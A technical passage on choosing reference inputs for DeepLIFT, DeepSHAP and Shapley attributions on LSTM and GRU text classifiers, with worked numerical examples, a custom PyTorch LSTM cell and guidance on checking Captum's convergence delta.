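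The main argument for using zeros comes from Sundararajan and colleagues, who say that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with a small norm (vector length). A word of no importance would then have an embedding of zero. They support this with their experience that the zero vector works well, but give no measurements of norms.

In the additive classifier from the previous section, a word contributes $w \cdot e_t$ to the logit, so a zero vector contributes nothing and is a sensible stand-in for "no word". But a word with a very long embedding can also contribute nothing, as long as the embedding is perpendicular to $w$. The gradient for $e_t$ points along $w$, so it doesn't shrink the perpendicular part, though weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters, would. An LSTM multiplies each embedding by four matrices, so there are fewer directions in which a long vector has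 no effect. This makes the link between unimportance and small norms more plausible for an LSTM, but doesn't guarantee it.

The argument also assumes that the embeddings changed during the classifier's training. Many classifiers use fixed embeddings from another model. The norms of those embeddings reflect the earlier training, so a word that is unimportant for classifying film reviews could have a norm of any size.

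Enguehard worries that zero may lie close to a meaningful word. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) also object to zeros in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, because replacing inputs with them makes the strong assumption that the zero vector carries no information in the model's vector space.

Sorting a classifier's vocabulary by embedding norm shows which view is right for that classifier. An embedding's norm is its distance from the zero vector, so the words with the smallest norms are closest to the reference. If *the*, *of* and the comma come first, the small-norm argument holds up. If *tedious* is among them, the zero reference is a poor choice for film reviews, because DeepLIFT multiplies by the difference from the reference and would tend to give *tedious* a small score even in reviews where it mattered.

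### Padding

The padding reference replaces every word with the padding token. It represents an empty document of the same length, and the network can process it as ordinary input because the token is in its vocabulary.

The padding token's vector depends on how the classifier was set up. Some programs keep it fixed at zero, which makes the padding and zero references identical, so reporting them as two separate checks counts one result twice. Others give it random values that stay fixed, or train it along with the words. Enguehard treats the padding vector as untrained and writes it as a row of zeros, while *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* suggests that training may have updated it. Each can be correct for a different model, so it is worth printing the vector before relying on either description.

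Recurrent classifiers learn to treat padding as a close to neutral input if they process it during training. If padding comes after the text, the network has to carry its result through the padding to the last step, so training favours a forget gate near 1 and an input gate near 0 at padded steps, which leaves the state almost unchanged. If padding comes before the text, the network learns to start reading from whatever state the padding leaves behind. But if the software skips padded steps, the token never affects the output during training, so its vector has no learned meaning.

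*Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (Liu and Avci, 2019) offers indirect evidence that networks can learn to treat padding as a token without effect. Liu and Avci trained a convolutional network to detect toxic comments, each padded to 100 tokens. After ordinary training, the embeddings closest to that of *gay* belonged to insults. After they retrained the network with a penalty on nonzero attributions to *gay* and other identity terms, the closest embedding was that of the padding token.

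A word that the network had learned to ignore thus ended up next to padding, as one would hope if padding is neutral. This also shows that a padding vector can lie right next to a real word. That did no harm here because the word had little effect, but a padding vector could also lie next to a word that matters to the classifier.

Padding is riskier when it replaces only some of the words. Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, warn that this can produce inputs outside the natural data, where the model's outputs may not be accurate. Shapley methods create such inputs more often than methods that only compare the full text with the full reference, because they put padding in the middle of sentences. If an LSTM was trained with padding at the end, its training data never included a real word after a padding token.

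### Unknown-word and mask tokens

Most classifiers with a fixed vocabulary use a single unknown-word token for words outside it, so an LSTM will usually have one. The reference replaces every word in the input with this token.

The meaning of the unknown-word token depends on the words it replaced during training. Liu and Avci kept only words that occurred at least five times. The words left out of such a vocabulary are rare names, misspellings and odd compounds, so the token comes to mean "some rare word". If people often misspell insults to get past a filter, the token may count as evidence of toxicity, and ordinary words would then get negative scores just for being ordinary. If the vocabulary covers every word in the training data, the token never occurs in training and keeps its random starting vector.

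Mask tokens come from models such as BERT, a transformer first trained to fill in words hidden by these tokens. Enguehard argues that the mask token is a better reference than padding because it replaced random words during training, which should ideally leave it about equally close to every word.

Enguehard's own method, sequential integrated gradients, also changes how much of the text the reference replaces. It gives each word its own reference, which is the original sentence with only that word masked. BERT's training hid only part of each sentence, so a sentence with one mask is much closer to its training data than a row of masks. However, the scores no longer divide up a single total. The scores for the dimensions of word $t$ add up to the change in output from masking that word, and the changes for different words can overlap. On one-sentence film reviews, the sum of all scores differed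 by 4.82 from the difference between the output on the text and the output on an all-mask reference, compared with 0.30 for ordinary integrated gradients.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (August 2026) takes the argument for masks further. It presents Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model that learns by restoring partly masked texts. For each training text, the procedure picks a masking level between 0 and 1 and hides each token with that probability, so the model sees texts with anywhere from almost no masks to nothing but masks. Every partly masked text that a Shapley method could produce therefore resembles something from training. The paper treats this resemblance as a condition for a valid attribution.

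Even when the reference is familiar input, the comparison still needs interpreting. A model that has learned to fill in masks treats a mask as a hidden word, which it can often predict from the neighbouring words. If we mask *waste* in "do n't waste your money .", the remaining words suggest *waste* quite strongly, so the output may barely change and *waste* may get a low score. That score correctly measures what the word adds to its context, but it would mislead a reader who wants to know whether the model responds to *waste*.

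Most LSTM classifiers have no mask token, and one added after training is just a random vector. One way around this is to retrain the classifier while randomly replacing words with the unknown-word token, so that the token comes to mean "missing". *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* credits earlier work with using masks this way during fine-tuning. However, the attributions then explain the retrained classifier, which may behave differently from the original.

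The other option is to leave the classifier alone and learn a reference vector for it. De Cao and colleagues replace each word's embedding $x_i$ with

$$\hat{x}_i = z_i \cdot x_i + (1 - z_i) \cdot b$$

where $z_i$ is 1 for a word that stays and 0 for a word that goes, and $b$ is the learned vector. A small additional network chooses the values of $z_i$. Training adjusts this network and $b$ together, so that they replace as many words as possible while keeping the classifier's output close to the original. The method works on recurrent networks, and De Cao and colleagues tried it on GRUs as well as on BERT.

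The resulting vector does little harm to the classifier's predictions when it replaces words the classifier doesn't need. It is less clear whether the vector would also be neutral in place of *waste*, because it rarely replaces that word during training.

### The output on an empty-looking text

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the model's output on the reference is near zero. When it is, the attributions add up to roughly the model's output on the input, so a reader can almost ignore the reference when interpreting them.

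The padding outputs mentioned in the first section come from *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, which applies this check to rows of masks as well:

| Tokens in the row | 1 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output with masks only | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Output with padding only | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

The experiments in that paper use BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, but the paper does not specify which model produced these outputs. The outputs cannot be probabilities, since some are above 1. For a single token, masks and padding give nearly the same output, but at 100 tokens the gap is large. If a text of that length had an output of 3.0, its word attributions would sum to 2.93 with masks as the reference but only 1.88 with padding.

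Aghababaei and colleagues ran a similar check on BERTAgent and preferred the zero vector, which gave outputs closer to zero than the mask did at every text length. The mask's output hardly changed with length. Padding and the mean embedding gave high outputs on very short and long texts, but between about 10 and 20 tokens their outputs were closer to zero than those of the other references, so a check on 15-token texts alone would have favored one of these two.

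These results come from transformers, and an LSTM's outputs will be different. But they can also depend on length, since an LSTM's memory changes even during empty steps. Suppose that, for one memory cell, the forget gate stays at 0.95 and each step adds 0.05 (invented numbers, and real gates would drift a little). After $T$ steps the cell contains

$$c_T = 0.05 \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} 0.95^k = 1 - 0.95^T$$

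This value is 0.05 after one step, 0.40 after ten, 0.92 after fifty and 0.99 after a hundred. The cell state grows even though the input contains no text. It would take longer to settle if the forget gate were closer to 1.

Attributions for a ten-word review and a hundred-word review start from different reference outputs, even though both use "the zero reference". So it makes sense to compute the reference output at several lengths typical of the texts.

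### The mean embedding

There are two versions of the mean embedding. The vocabulary mean gives each of the $V$ words in the vocabulary the same weight. The frequency-weighted mean gives each word $v$ a weight equal to its share $p_v$ of all the words in a corpus:

$$m_{\text{vocab}} = \frac{1}{V} \sum_v e_v, \qquad m_{\text{freq}} = \sum_v p_v\, e_v$$

Aghababaei and colleagues used the vocabulary mean, which requires only the embedding table. The frequency-weighted mean also requires word counts, preferably from the data the classifier will process.

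Weighting by frequency matters because most words in a vocabulary are rare. The vocabulary mean gives *lacklustre* the same weight as *the*, even though *the* is far more common in running text. The frequency-weighted mean therefore represents a typical word much better.

For an additive classifier this can be made exact. With $m_{\text{freq}}$ at every position, word $v$ gets the score $w \cdot (e_v - m_{\text{freq}})$. Averaged over the words of the corpus, the scores come to

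$$\sum_v p_v\, w \cdot (e_v - m_{\text{freq}}) = w \cdot m_{\text{freq}} - w \cdot m_{\text{freq}} = 0$$

So the average word in running text scores zero. A positive score means a word favours the class more than a typical word does, and a negative score means it favours the class less. With the vocabulary mean, the average vocabulary entry scores zero instead.

In an invented example of a corpus with only four words, the terms $w \cdot e_v$ average 0.30 over the vocabulary and 0.19 over the corpus.

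| Word | Share of corpus | Score, zero reference | Score, vocabulary mean | Score, frequency-weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *the* | 60% | 0.10 | −0.20 | −0.09 |
| *film* | 30% | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| *superb* | 5% | 2.00 | 1.70 | 1.81 |
| *dull* | 5% | −1.20 | −1.50 | −1.39 |

*Film* looks mildly positive with the zero reference and with the frequency-weighted mean, but neutral with the vocabulary mean. *The* changes from slightly positive to slightly negative when either mean replaces the zero reference. The strong words look almost the same with all three references.

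In the additive case, the reference output for a text of $T$ words is $b + T\, w \cdot m_{\text{freq}}$. This is the average logit of texts of that length, provided that long and short texts use words in the same proportions. The scores therefore add up to how much more positive the text is than the average text of its length.

Shrikumar and colleagues used the typical frequencies of the four letters as the reference in their DNA experiments, and the frequency-weighted mean is the direct counterpart for words. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) mention those experiments in *Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding* when explaining why references for language are hard to define. If each word is written as a list with a 1 at its place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else, averaging these lists over a corpus gives the word frequencies. Averaging the word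 embeddings with these frequencies as weights gives $m_{\text{freq}}$.

One practical mistake is to count padding as words when computing the mean. If 60% of the positions in the training data are padding with a zero vector, the mean shrinks to 40% of its proper size, closer to the zero reference. The mean should also exclude start and end markers.

A more serious problem is that no word lies at the mean. Averaging the embeddings of *excellent* and *awful* gives a vector between them, but nothing in training makes the network treat that vector as a neutral word. In an LSTM, a gate's response to the average embedding can also differ from its average response to real words. Suppose an input gate receives −4 from nine words out of ten and +4 from the tenth, perhaps *not*. The gate's average opening over the ten words is about 0.11, but the average input, −3.2, opens it to only 0.04. With the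 mean embedding as the reference, this gate is almost shut at every step, although words in real texts occasionally open it almost fully.

The vocabulary mean can also be almost the same as the zero reference. If 10,000 embeddings pointed in random directions, their mean would have only about a hundredth of the norm of a typical embedding. Real embeddings usually share some common direction, so their mean is further from zero. This was presumably true in BERTAgent, where the mean gave the highest output on long texts and zero gave one of the lowest. Comparing the norm of the mean with the norm of a typical word embedding shows how far apart the two references are.

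### Real texts

A reference made of real words avoids vectors that the network was not trained on, but the choice of words determines what the scores mean.

#### A neutral sentence

Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, wrote neutral sentences as references for FinBERT, a version of BERT that classifies financial text as positive, neutral or negative. Their output is the probability of "positive" minus the probability of "negative", so it ranges from −1 to 1. For a sentence about a company that reported "strong earnings for this quarter", the output is 0.94. Its reference, "The company reported financial statement for this year", has an output of −0.04.

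With three phrases as the players, the baseline Shapley values are 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for "for this quarter". They add up to 0.98, the difference between the outputs for the two sentences. "The company reported" is in both sentences, so it gets no credit.

This explanation is easy to read because the comparison is explicit. The text is positive compared with a plain announcement because of the word "strong". When Chen and Guo changed "strong" to "stable", the output fell to 0.87, "stable" scored 0.57 and "earnings" rose to 0.34. "Earnings" and its replacement had not changed, so the rise comes from how FinBERT combines the two words. Chen and Guo suggest that "stable" is vague until the reader knows what is stable.

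The result depends on which word, if any, fills each slot in the reference. "Strong" has no counterpart in the reference sentence, so Chen and Guo left it out. They list "weak" as another word that could go in the same place. A reference about weak earnings might have an output of −0.9, and the scores would have to add up to 1.84. "Strong" would probably get most of that, since it would have to account for the whole difference between bad news and good news.

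Hand-written references are also awkward for DeepLIFT, which compares the text and the reference token by token. The reference must have the same number of tokens as the text, with each token in the position of its counterpart, so it is hard to pair "earnings" with "financial statement." Shapley methods can swap phrases of different lengths.

#### A replacement that fits the context

Miglani and colleagues recommend references that fit the surrounding text and stay within the natural data distribution. In their example, a language model prompt describes Dave, a lawyer who lives in Palm Coast, Florida, and the reference replaces Dave with Sarah, Palm Coast with Seattle and lawyer with doctor. The whole city name has to change at once, because replacing only *Palm* would produce a city that does not exist. They also suggest treating the city and state as one unit, since the two usually go together.

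This comparison is much narrower than one with an empty text. The score for "Palm Coast" shows what this city contributes compared with another city, and leaves out anything that any city name would contribute. For names, Miglani and colleagues drew replacements from a distribution of common first names. Against these replacements, "Dave" made the model more likely to list golf among the man's interests and less likely to list cooking. Because the replacements are also names, these scores reflect what "Dave" specifically suggests, which probably includes his sex.

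For a film review, the same approach might replace *superb* with *recent* or *long*, adjectives that fit the sentence and convey little about quality. This works well for a handful of words, but choosing replacements by hand for every word of a thousand reviews is hardly practical.

#### An earlier version of the text

If the question is what changed in a document, the obvious reference is its previous version. Chen and Guo show this with the risk sections of companies' annual reports. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rate the risk from 0 to 10 and divided the rating among the section's headings.

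For Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, the reference for the 2022 report was an empty text. The rating was 10, of which credit risks accounted for 4.04 and market and liquidity risks for 2.75. For the shoe company Crocs, the reference for the 2021 report was the 2020 report. Financial and accounting risks scored 2.80, and risks specific to the company and its strategy scored 1.84, after Crocs took on debt to buy another brand. Economic risks scored −0.70 because the pandemic had become less of a threat.

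A description of economic risks should never get a negative score when the reference is an empty text, since it can only add to the rating, but a negative score makes sense when the reference is last year's report. Chen and Guo consider both references valid for different purposes. However, the two kinds of rating are not directly comparable, because Chen and Guo used a different prompt for each.

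The same approach would also work for an edited post or a revised product description. Alignment is again a problem for DeepLIFT. If the author inserted one word near the beginning, every later word moves by one position and no longer matches the word at that position in the other version. Using Shapley values to compare whole sentences or paragraphs avoids this.

#### A set of texts

A reference set consists of several texts, usually from the training data. The program scores the input text against each one and averages the scores. (Averaging the texts' embeddings first is a different calculation, as the previous section explained.) The averaged scores describe how the input text differs from the population the set represents, such as all reviews or only the negative ones.

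The set can also consist of texts that resemble the one being explained. Zhang and colleagues search for neighbours in a hidden layer of the classifier and accept only texts within a certain distance. They avoid a separate similarity model because it would add another black box to the explanation. In an LSTM, this search could use the final hidden state.

Their method, though, uses the neighbours to raise the score of a word if similar words have large gradients in the neighbouring texts. In a product description for a computer, for example, the memory size can gain importance because it matters in other descriptions of computers. Using the same texts as a DeepLIFT reference set would have nearly the reverse effect, because anything the neighbours share with the text would tend to lose credit. Neighbours also tend to have similar outputs, so there would be little difference in output to divide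 among the words.

Using real reviews as references avoids strange vectors, but comparing reviews position by position is arbitrary because the fifth word of one has no particular relation to the fifth word of another. Shapley methods also mix words from the two reviews, which produces incoherent text. When the reviews differ in length, the program again has to add padding to the shorter one. Averaging over many references makes a word's score depend less on any one accidental pairing.

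#### The text's own words in another order

Shrikumar and colleagues also used shuffled copies of a DNA sequence as references. Zhang and colleagues object that shuffled text may not make grammatical sense. Shuffling also leaves the additive classifier's output unchanged, so the scores must add up to zero. Each word's score, averaged over all possible orders, is its own term minus the average term in that text. For "not good film" from the previous section, with terms of −0.2, 1.0 and 0.3, the scores are −0.57, 0.63 and −0.07.

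Using shuffled copies of the text as the reference compares each word with the other words in the same text. If the model ignores word order, even a glowing review gets as much negative credit as positive. For an LSTM, the total shows how much word order affects the output. That can be worth knowing for phrases like "not good, just long" and "not long, just good", but it does little to explain why a review as a whole counts as positive.

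### References with a neutral output

All the references so far are chosen by their input, whatever output results, but a reference can also be chosen by its output. Liu and Avci describe a good reference as one that leaves the model as uncertain as possible. Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020), in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, instead base the reference on the decision that someone will make. If a bank refuses credit above a certain predicted risk, the reference should be an applicant whose predicted risk is exactly at that threshold.

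With two classes, the neutral probability is 0.5, which corresponds to a logit of zero. Sundararajan and colleagues instead recommend a baseline with a near-zero score, where the score is a probability. That works for an image network with a thousand classes, because a blank image should get a probability near zero for "elephant". In a two-class review classifier, however, a probability near zero for "positive" means a probability near one for "negative".

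Even 0.5 may not be the natural choice. Only 9.7% of the training comments that Liu and Avci used were toxic. If a classifier gives a comment a 0.3 probability of being toxic, its word scores add up to −0.85 on the logit scale against a borderline reference at 0.5, but to +1.38 against a reference at 0.097. The comment is more toxic than usual, but not toxic enough for removal. Its author might want the first comparison, while a moderator looking for early signs of trouble might want the second.

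Many inputs can give the same output, so Izzo and colleagues add a second condition, that no input feature be unusually extreme compared with the others. For a model with a single layer, they set every feature with a positive weight to its $p$-th percentile in the data and every feature with a negative weight to its $(100 - p)$-th percentile. The output is at its lowest when $p = 0$ and its highest when $p = 100$, and a search finds the value of $p$ in between at which it crosses the threshold.

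For networks with several layers, the method treats each unit as a small single-layer model and works backwards from the output. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers. Izzo and colleagues tested the method on numerical data, including 23 features of credit card customers, and left recurrent networks to future work. The method would be hard to extend to an LSTM, because every word adds another step to work back through. The percentile of a single embedding dimension also has no obvious meaning.

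For text, an easy substitute is to search the data for real examples whose output is near the threshold. Some of these reviews will be neutral because they contain no opinion, such as "I saw it on Tuesday", and others because their opinions cancel, such as "great cast, dreadful script". The second example would make a bad reference because *great* would lose credit in any review that has it in the same position.

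Sundararajan and colleagues give a more extreme example from image recognition. One can alter a picture of a microscope very slightly so that the network's score for "elephant" is zero. The output passes the check, but the attributions may reflect features of the altered picture. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore also want the reference to contain no signal. Similarly, a search over embeddings for an LSTM could find vectors that give a logit of exactly zero but resemble no text.

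A neutral output has another side effect, which is easy to see in the additive classifier. For a text of $T$ words, the reference vector has to satisfy $b + T\, w \cdot r = 0$. Substituting this into the formula for the scores gives

$$\phi_t = w \cdot e_t + \frac{b}{T}$$

The word scores now include the classifier's bias, divided equally among the words. If $b = -0.6$, each word of "not good film" loses 0.2, and the scores are −0.4, 0.8 and 0.1, which add up to the logit, 0.5. In a text of twelve words, *good* would lose only 0.05. Its score therefore depends on the length of the text, although the classifier treats the word the same way in both.

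### Deleting words

Deletion removes words without replacing them. To score *waste*, one runs the classifier without it and subtracts the result from the original output. A Shapley method can run the classifier on each subset of the words, kept in their original order, so the reference is a text with no words. Given this empty text, an LSTM keeps its initial hidden state of zero, so its logit is the bias of the final linear layer.

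Deleting words is an attractive way to define their absence, and it avoids the memory that a recurrent model builds up over a row of zeros. DeepLIFT cannot use deletion, because the shorter text has no units to compare at the missing steps.

Deleting a word can also change how the classifier treats the other words. In an LSTM, it removes one forget gate from the product that shrinks all earlier words, so those words count slightly more or less than before. The next word also follows a different neighbour. How much this matters depends on the word. Removing an adjective often leaves a natural sentence, while removing a verb such as *waste* leaves a much stranger one. Chen and Guo give an example with the phrase "a leading AI lending marketplace", where the sentence is good English with "AI", "lending", both or neither. With neither word, their classifier gave a probability of 0.24 for the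 technology sector. Adding "AI" raised it to 0.82, adding "lending" lowered it to 0.05, and adding both gave 0.56. The Shapley scores are 0.55 for "AI" and −0.22 for "lending".

Removing one word at a time can miss words that make the same point. In the previous section's example, deleting either complaint changes nothing, so both seem unimportant. Deleting as many words as possible can also hide inputs that the network used. De Cao and colleagues trained a GRU to decide whether a row of digits contains more 8s than 1s, and it was over 99% accurate. They then searched for the smallest part of the row that still gave the same answer. It was always a single digit, since one 8 is more than no 1s. The network must have counted all the 8s and 1s to be right so often, but the search result left out all but one of them. De Cao and colleagues use the term hindsight bias for the mistake of concluding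 that the network did not use an input because it can be dropped afterwards.

### The candidates side by side

| Reference | How to build it | What the scores compare the text with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | All-zero embedding for every word | The same number of steps without word input | May lie near a meaningful word |
| Padding | Padding token for every word | An empty document of the same length | Output can vary with length; sometimes identical to zero |
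| Unknown-word token | Unknown-word token for every word | A row of unidentified rare words | Carries whatever rare words have in common |
| Mask token | Mask token for every word, or for one at a time | Missing words that the model can partly guess | Means nothing unless training included it |
| Learned vector | Train a vector to replace dispensable words | A text of fillers that barely affect the output | May not be neutral in place of important words |
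| Vocabulary mean | Average of the embedding table | The average dictionary entry | Rare words dominate; no word lies there |
| Frequency-weighted mean | Average weighted by word counts | A typical word in running text | No word lies there |
| Neutral sentence | Rewrite the text without its opinion | A plain statement on the same subject | Depends on the writer; hard to align for DeepLIFT |
| Earlier version | Use the previous text | The wording before the change | Insertions shift all later words |
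| Reference set | Sample real texts and average the scores | The population they come from | Arbitrary pairing of positions; more computation |
| Neutral output | Find an input at the decision threshold | A borderline case | Many inputs qualify, including meaningless ones |
| Deletion | Remove the word | The remaining words alone | Can leave odd sentences; unavailable in DeepLIFT |

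## Running DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP on an LSTM or GRU

Common software can compute wrong scores on an LSTM or GRU, and the size of the error depends on the reference. A fault in the code can therefore look like an effect of the reference, so comparing references makes sense only if the scores for each one are valid.

### Gates multiply two changing values

The Rescale rule divides the change in a function's output by the change in its single input, but a gate multiplies two values, and both usually differ between the text and the reference. An LSTM has three such products at every step: the input gate times the candidate, the forget gate times the old memory, and the output gate times $\tanh(c_t)$. A GRU also has three, two in the weighted mix that forms its new state and one where the reset gate scales the old state.

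The product $f = x_1 x_2$, where $x_1$ is the signal and $x_2$ is the gate, shows what can go wrong. If both inputs have a reference of 0, the output changes by 2 between the reference and $(2, 1)$.

Plain gradients use the other input's value on the text as the multiplier. The signal gets $1 \times 2 = 2$ and the gate gets $2 \times 1 = 2$, for a total of 4. This is twice the real change because both inputs get full credit for their joint effect. For any reference value $r$, the total differs from the real change by $(x_1 - r)(x_2 - r)$.

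With averaged multipliers, each input's multiplier is the mean of the other input's text and reference values, which here is 0.5 for the signal and 1 for the gate. Each input then gets a credit of 1, which is also its Shapley value. In the third treatment, the gate is a fixed weight, so the signal gets all the credit, 2, and the gate gets none.

| Reference value $r$ | Real change | Plain gradients | Averaged multipliers | Gate as fixed weight |
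|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 3 + 0 = 3 |

Moving the reference from 1 to −1 raises the gate's score from 0 to 4 with plain gradients, but only from 0 to 1 with averaged multipliers, so most of the increase with plain gradients is an error. All three treatments agree when the reference is 1, so testing only that reference would not reveal the problem.

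This changes how to interpret Ancona and colleagues' report that DeepLIFT fails on LSTMs, because they sent ordinary gradients through the products. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) point out in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* that the relevance scores then no longer sum to the change in the output, and they consider the results for recurrent networks inconclusive.

### How much credit the gate should get

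The fixed-weight treatment comes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Arras and colleagues introduced this treatment in 2017, arguing that a gate already has its effect in the forward pass, where it controls how much of the signal gets through. If the gate is nearly closed, little of the signal reaches later layers, so the signal receives little credit.

Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, add a mathematical justification. They expand the gated product around the nearest point where it is zero. A sigmoid gate never reaches zero, so the signal must be zero at that point, while the gate can keep its actual value. The whole change in the product therefore comes from the signal.

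Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, applied the same treatment to DeepLIFT on LSTMs and GRUs, with all-zero embeddings as the reference. DeepLIFT and LRP were the most consistent methods in their tests, so DeepLIFT can work on recurrent networks, at least with this reference.

The justification fits DeepLIFT less well, however, because DeepLIFT takes the signal's reference value from a second forward pass, and that value is often not zero. Suppose an input gate is 0.9 on the text and 0.1 on the reference, and the candidate is 0.8 on the text and 0.7 on the reference. Their product rises from 0.07 on the reference to 0.72 on the text, a change of 0.65. Treating the gate as a fixed weight of 0.9 gives the candidate $0.9 \times (0.8 - 0.7) = 0.09$ and leaves the other 0.56 unattributed. The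 missing part is the change in the gate times the candidate's reference value, $(0.9 - 0.1) \times 0.7$, so it varies with the reference.

A program can avoid the loss by also holding the gates at the values they had for the text during the reference pass. However, the scores then sum to the difference between the output for the text and an output that the real classifier never gives for the reference.

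Experiments by Arras, Osman and colleagues still support assigning no relevance to the gate. They trained small LSTMs to add or subtract two numbers hidden in a sequence, so the correct attributions were known. On subtraction, when LRP treated the gate as a fixed weight, its scores had correlations of 0.985 and −0.993 with the two numbers. When LRP split each product's relevance equally, the correlations were only 0.08 and −0.29.

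They also removed up to three words from film reviews that an LSTM had classified correctly, starting with the highest-scoring words. On a scale where random removal scores 0 and the strongest comparison method scores 100, the fixed-weight treatment scored 97 and the equal split scored −3.

These numbers are for LRP, and neither experiment tested averaged multipliers in DeepLIFT. An equal split matches averaged multipliers only when both reference values are zero, but a sigmoid gate with no input and no bias has a value of 0.5. In the earlier example with that reference value, the gate got 0.16 of the 0.72, well below half. The poor result for the equal split is still a reason for caution about averaged multipliers.

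Averaged multipliers are better for comparing references because their scores sum to the difference between the model's output on the input and on the reference, whichever reference is used. Repeating the main result with fixed-weight gates is a useful check on whether it depends on how the gates are treated.

### What happens inside PyTorch's built-in layers

Captum runs the text and the reference through the classifier as one batch, then computes gradients, replacing the gradient of each supported nonlinear function with the Rescale ratio. To do this, it needs access to each function separately. PyTorch's built-in LSTM and GRU perform all their steps inside a single operation, so Captum cannot access their tanh and sigmoid functions, according to its *DeepLift* documentation.

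The June 2026 source code supports more operations than earlier versions, which relied on separate activation modules. It applies the Rescale rule to direct calls of sigmoid and tanh, and it splits products symmetrically, which for $x_1 x_2$ amounts to averaging the multipliers. It still does not support the built-in LSTM and GRU.

It follows from the code that ordinary gradients pass through these layers. If only a linear layer comes after the LSTM, the score of word $t$ is

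$$\phi_t = (x_t - r_t) \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_t}$$

The gradient is computed at the text itself, so the reference affects the score only through the difference $x_t - r_t$. With a zero reference, the DeepLIFT score is therefore just gradient times input. If the classifier has more nonlinear layers after the LSTM, the reference also affects the score through those layers.

Even in a single step, plain gradients can give a smaller score to the word with the larger effect. Suppose a word feeds 2.2 into the input gate's sigmoid and 1.1 into the candidate's tanh, and the zero reference feeds 0 into both. The word adds 0.72 to the memory, but plain gradients give it only 0.51. A stronger word that feeds the same 2.2 into the sigmoid but 3 into the tanh adds 0.90, and plain gradients give it only 0.22 because the tanh is almost flat there. The Rescale rule with averaged multipliers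 gives 0.72 and 0.90, matching what each word adds.

The formula is linear in the reference, so averaging the scores over a reference set gives the same result as scoring once against the set's average. A correct calculation on an LSTM would normally give different results for the two, so comparing them is a simple test. If they match to the last decimal, the reference is probably not reaching the gates.

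### Writing a custom cell

The remedy is to write the recurrent steps out in Python and copy the trained weights into them. For a one-layer LSTM that processes the text in one direction, the core is short:

```python
def forward(self, x):                 # x: texts, words, dimensions
    h = c = x.new_zeros(x.shape[0], self.hidden_size)
    for t in range(x.shape[1]):
        a = F.linear(x[:, t], self.W_ih, self.b_ih) \
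          + F.linear(h, self.W_hh, self.b_hh)
        i, f, g, o = a.chunk(4, dim=1)
        c = torch.sigmoid(i) * torch.tanh(g) + torch.sigmoid(f) * c
        h = torch.sigmoid(o) * torch.tanh(c)
    return self.out(h)                # logits
```

The custom version should give the same logits as the original, apart from rounding, on a few dozen texts. PyTorch's GRU swaps the roles of $z_t$ and $1 - z_t$ compared with the formula in the first section, and it applies the reset gate after multiplying the old state by its weight matrix. A custom GRU that misses either detail can give different logits.

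Reusing one tanh module at every step does not work, because Captum raises an error when a network uses the same activation module twice. The direct function calls above avoid this error, but only in a version with the new rules. PyTorch's built-in single-step cell, `LSTMCell`, does not work either, because it also hides its gates. The documentation suggests TorchScript, a PyTorch compiler, for speed, but compiled code may hide the function calls again, so a plain Python loop is a safer start.

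One can test how an installed version handles products by running it on a tiny model that computes $x_1 x_2$, with input $(2, 1)$ and a zero reference. Scores of 1 and 1 mean it averages multipliers, and scores of 2 and 2 mean it uses plain gradients.

### The convergence delta

Most of these faults leave a trace in the convergence delta, the gap between the sum of the scores and the change they should explain:

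$$\delta = \sum_t \phi_t - \big[f(x) - f(r)\big]$$

The error is $4 - 2 = 2$ for the product with plain gradients and $0.51 - 0.72 = -0.21$ for the first word in the one-step example. Counting a joint effect twice can make the total too large, while a flat sigmoid or tanh makes it too small. These errors may partly cancel in a long text, so it is better to check many texts and more than one reference.

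Captum returns the delta if the user sets `return_convergence_delta=True`, and Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* treats its absolute value as the approximation error. DeepLIFT's delta should be only rounding error. Integrated gradients can have a larger delta because it used too few steps, but DeepLIFT doesn't use steps.

tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* shows how clear the signal can be. tangermeme is a library for DNA models, and its example is a convolutional network with a nonlinear layer that the software wrongly treated as linear. The deltas for 20 references lay between 0.66 and 1.40. After registration of the layer as nonlinear, they fell to about one ten-millionth. By default, tangermeme's *deep lift shap* function uses a warning threshold of 0.001, which is also a reasonable starting point for an LSTM's logits.

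A large delta can also occur when the scores are correct. In the same example, Captum reported deltas between −2.3 and −3.8 for correct scores because it computed the delta after applying the user's custom function to adjust them. The delta should be computed before any such adjustment, and before dividing the scores by their overall size. With a reference set, the deltas should also be checked before averaging, since positive and negative deltas from different references can cancel. Captum's `DeepLiftShap` returns a separate delta for each pair of text and reference.

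A small delta does not show that the program used the intended reference or assigned credit to the right words. If the program used padding instead of zeros, both sides of the equation contain the same mistake, so the delta can still be small.

### What the program really uses as the reference

DeepLIFT has to start from the embeddings. The number a tokenizer gives each word serves only to look up its embedding, so multiplying by the difference between that number and a reference number is meaningless. You can split the classifier and pass the embeddings directly to its recurrent part, as the code above does. Captum's `LayerDeepLift` can score the output of the embedding layer instead, but it takes the reference as token numbers, so you can't use the mean embedding, which has no token number.

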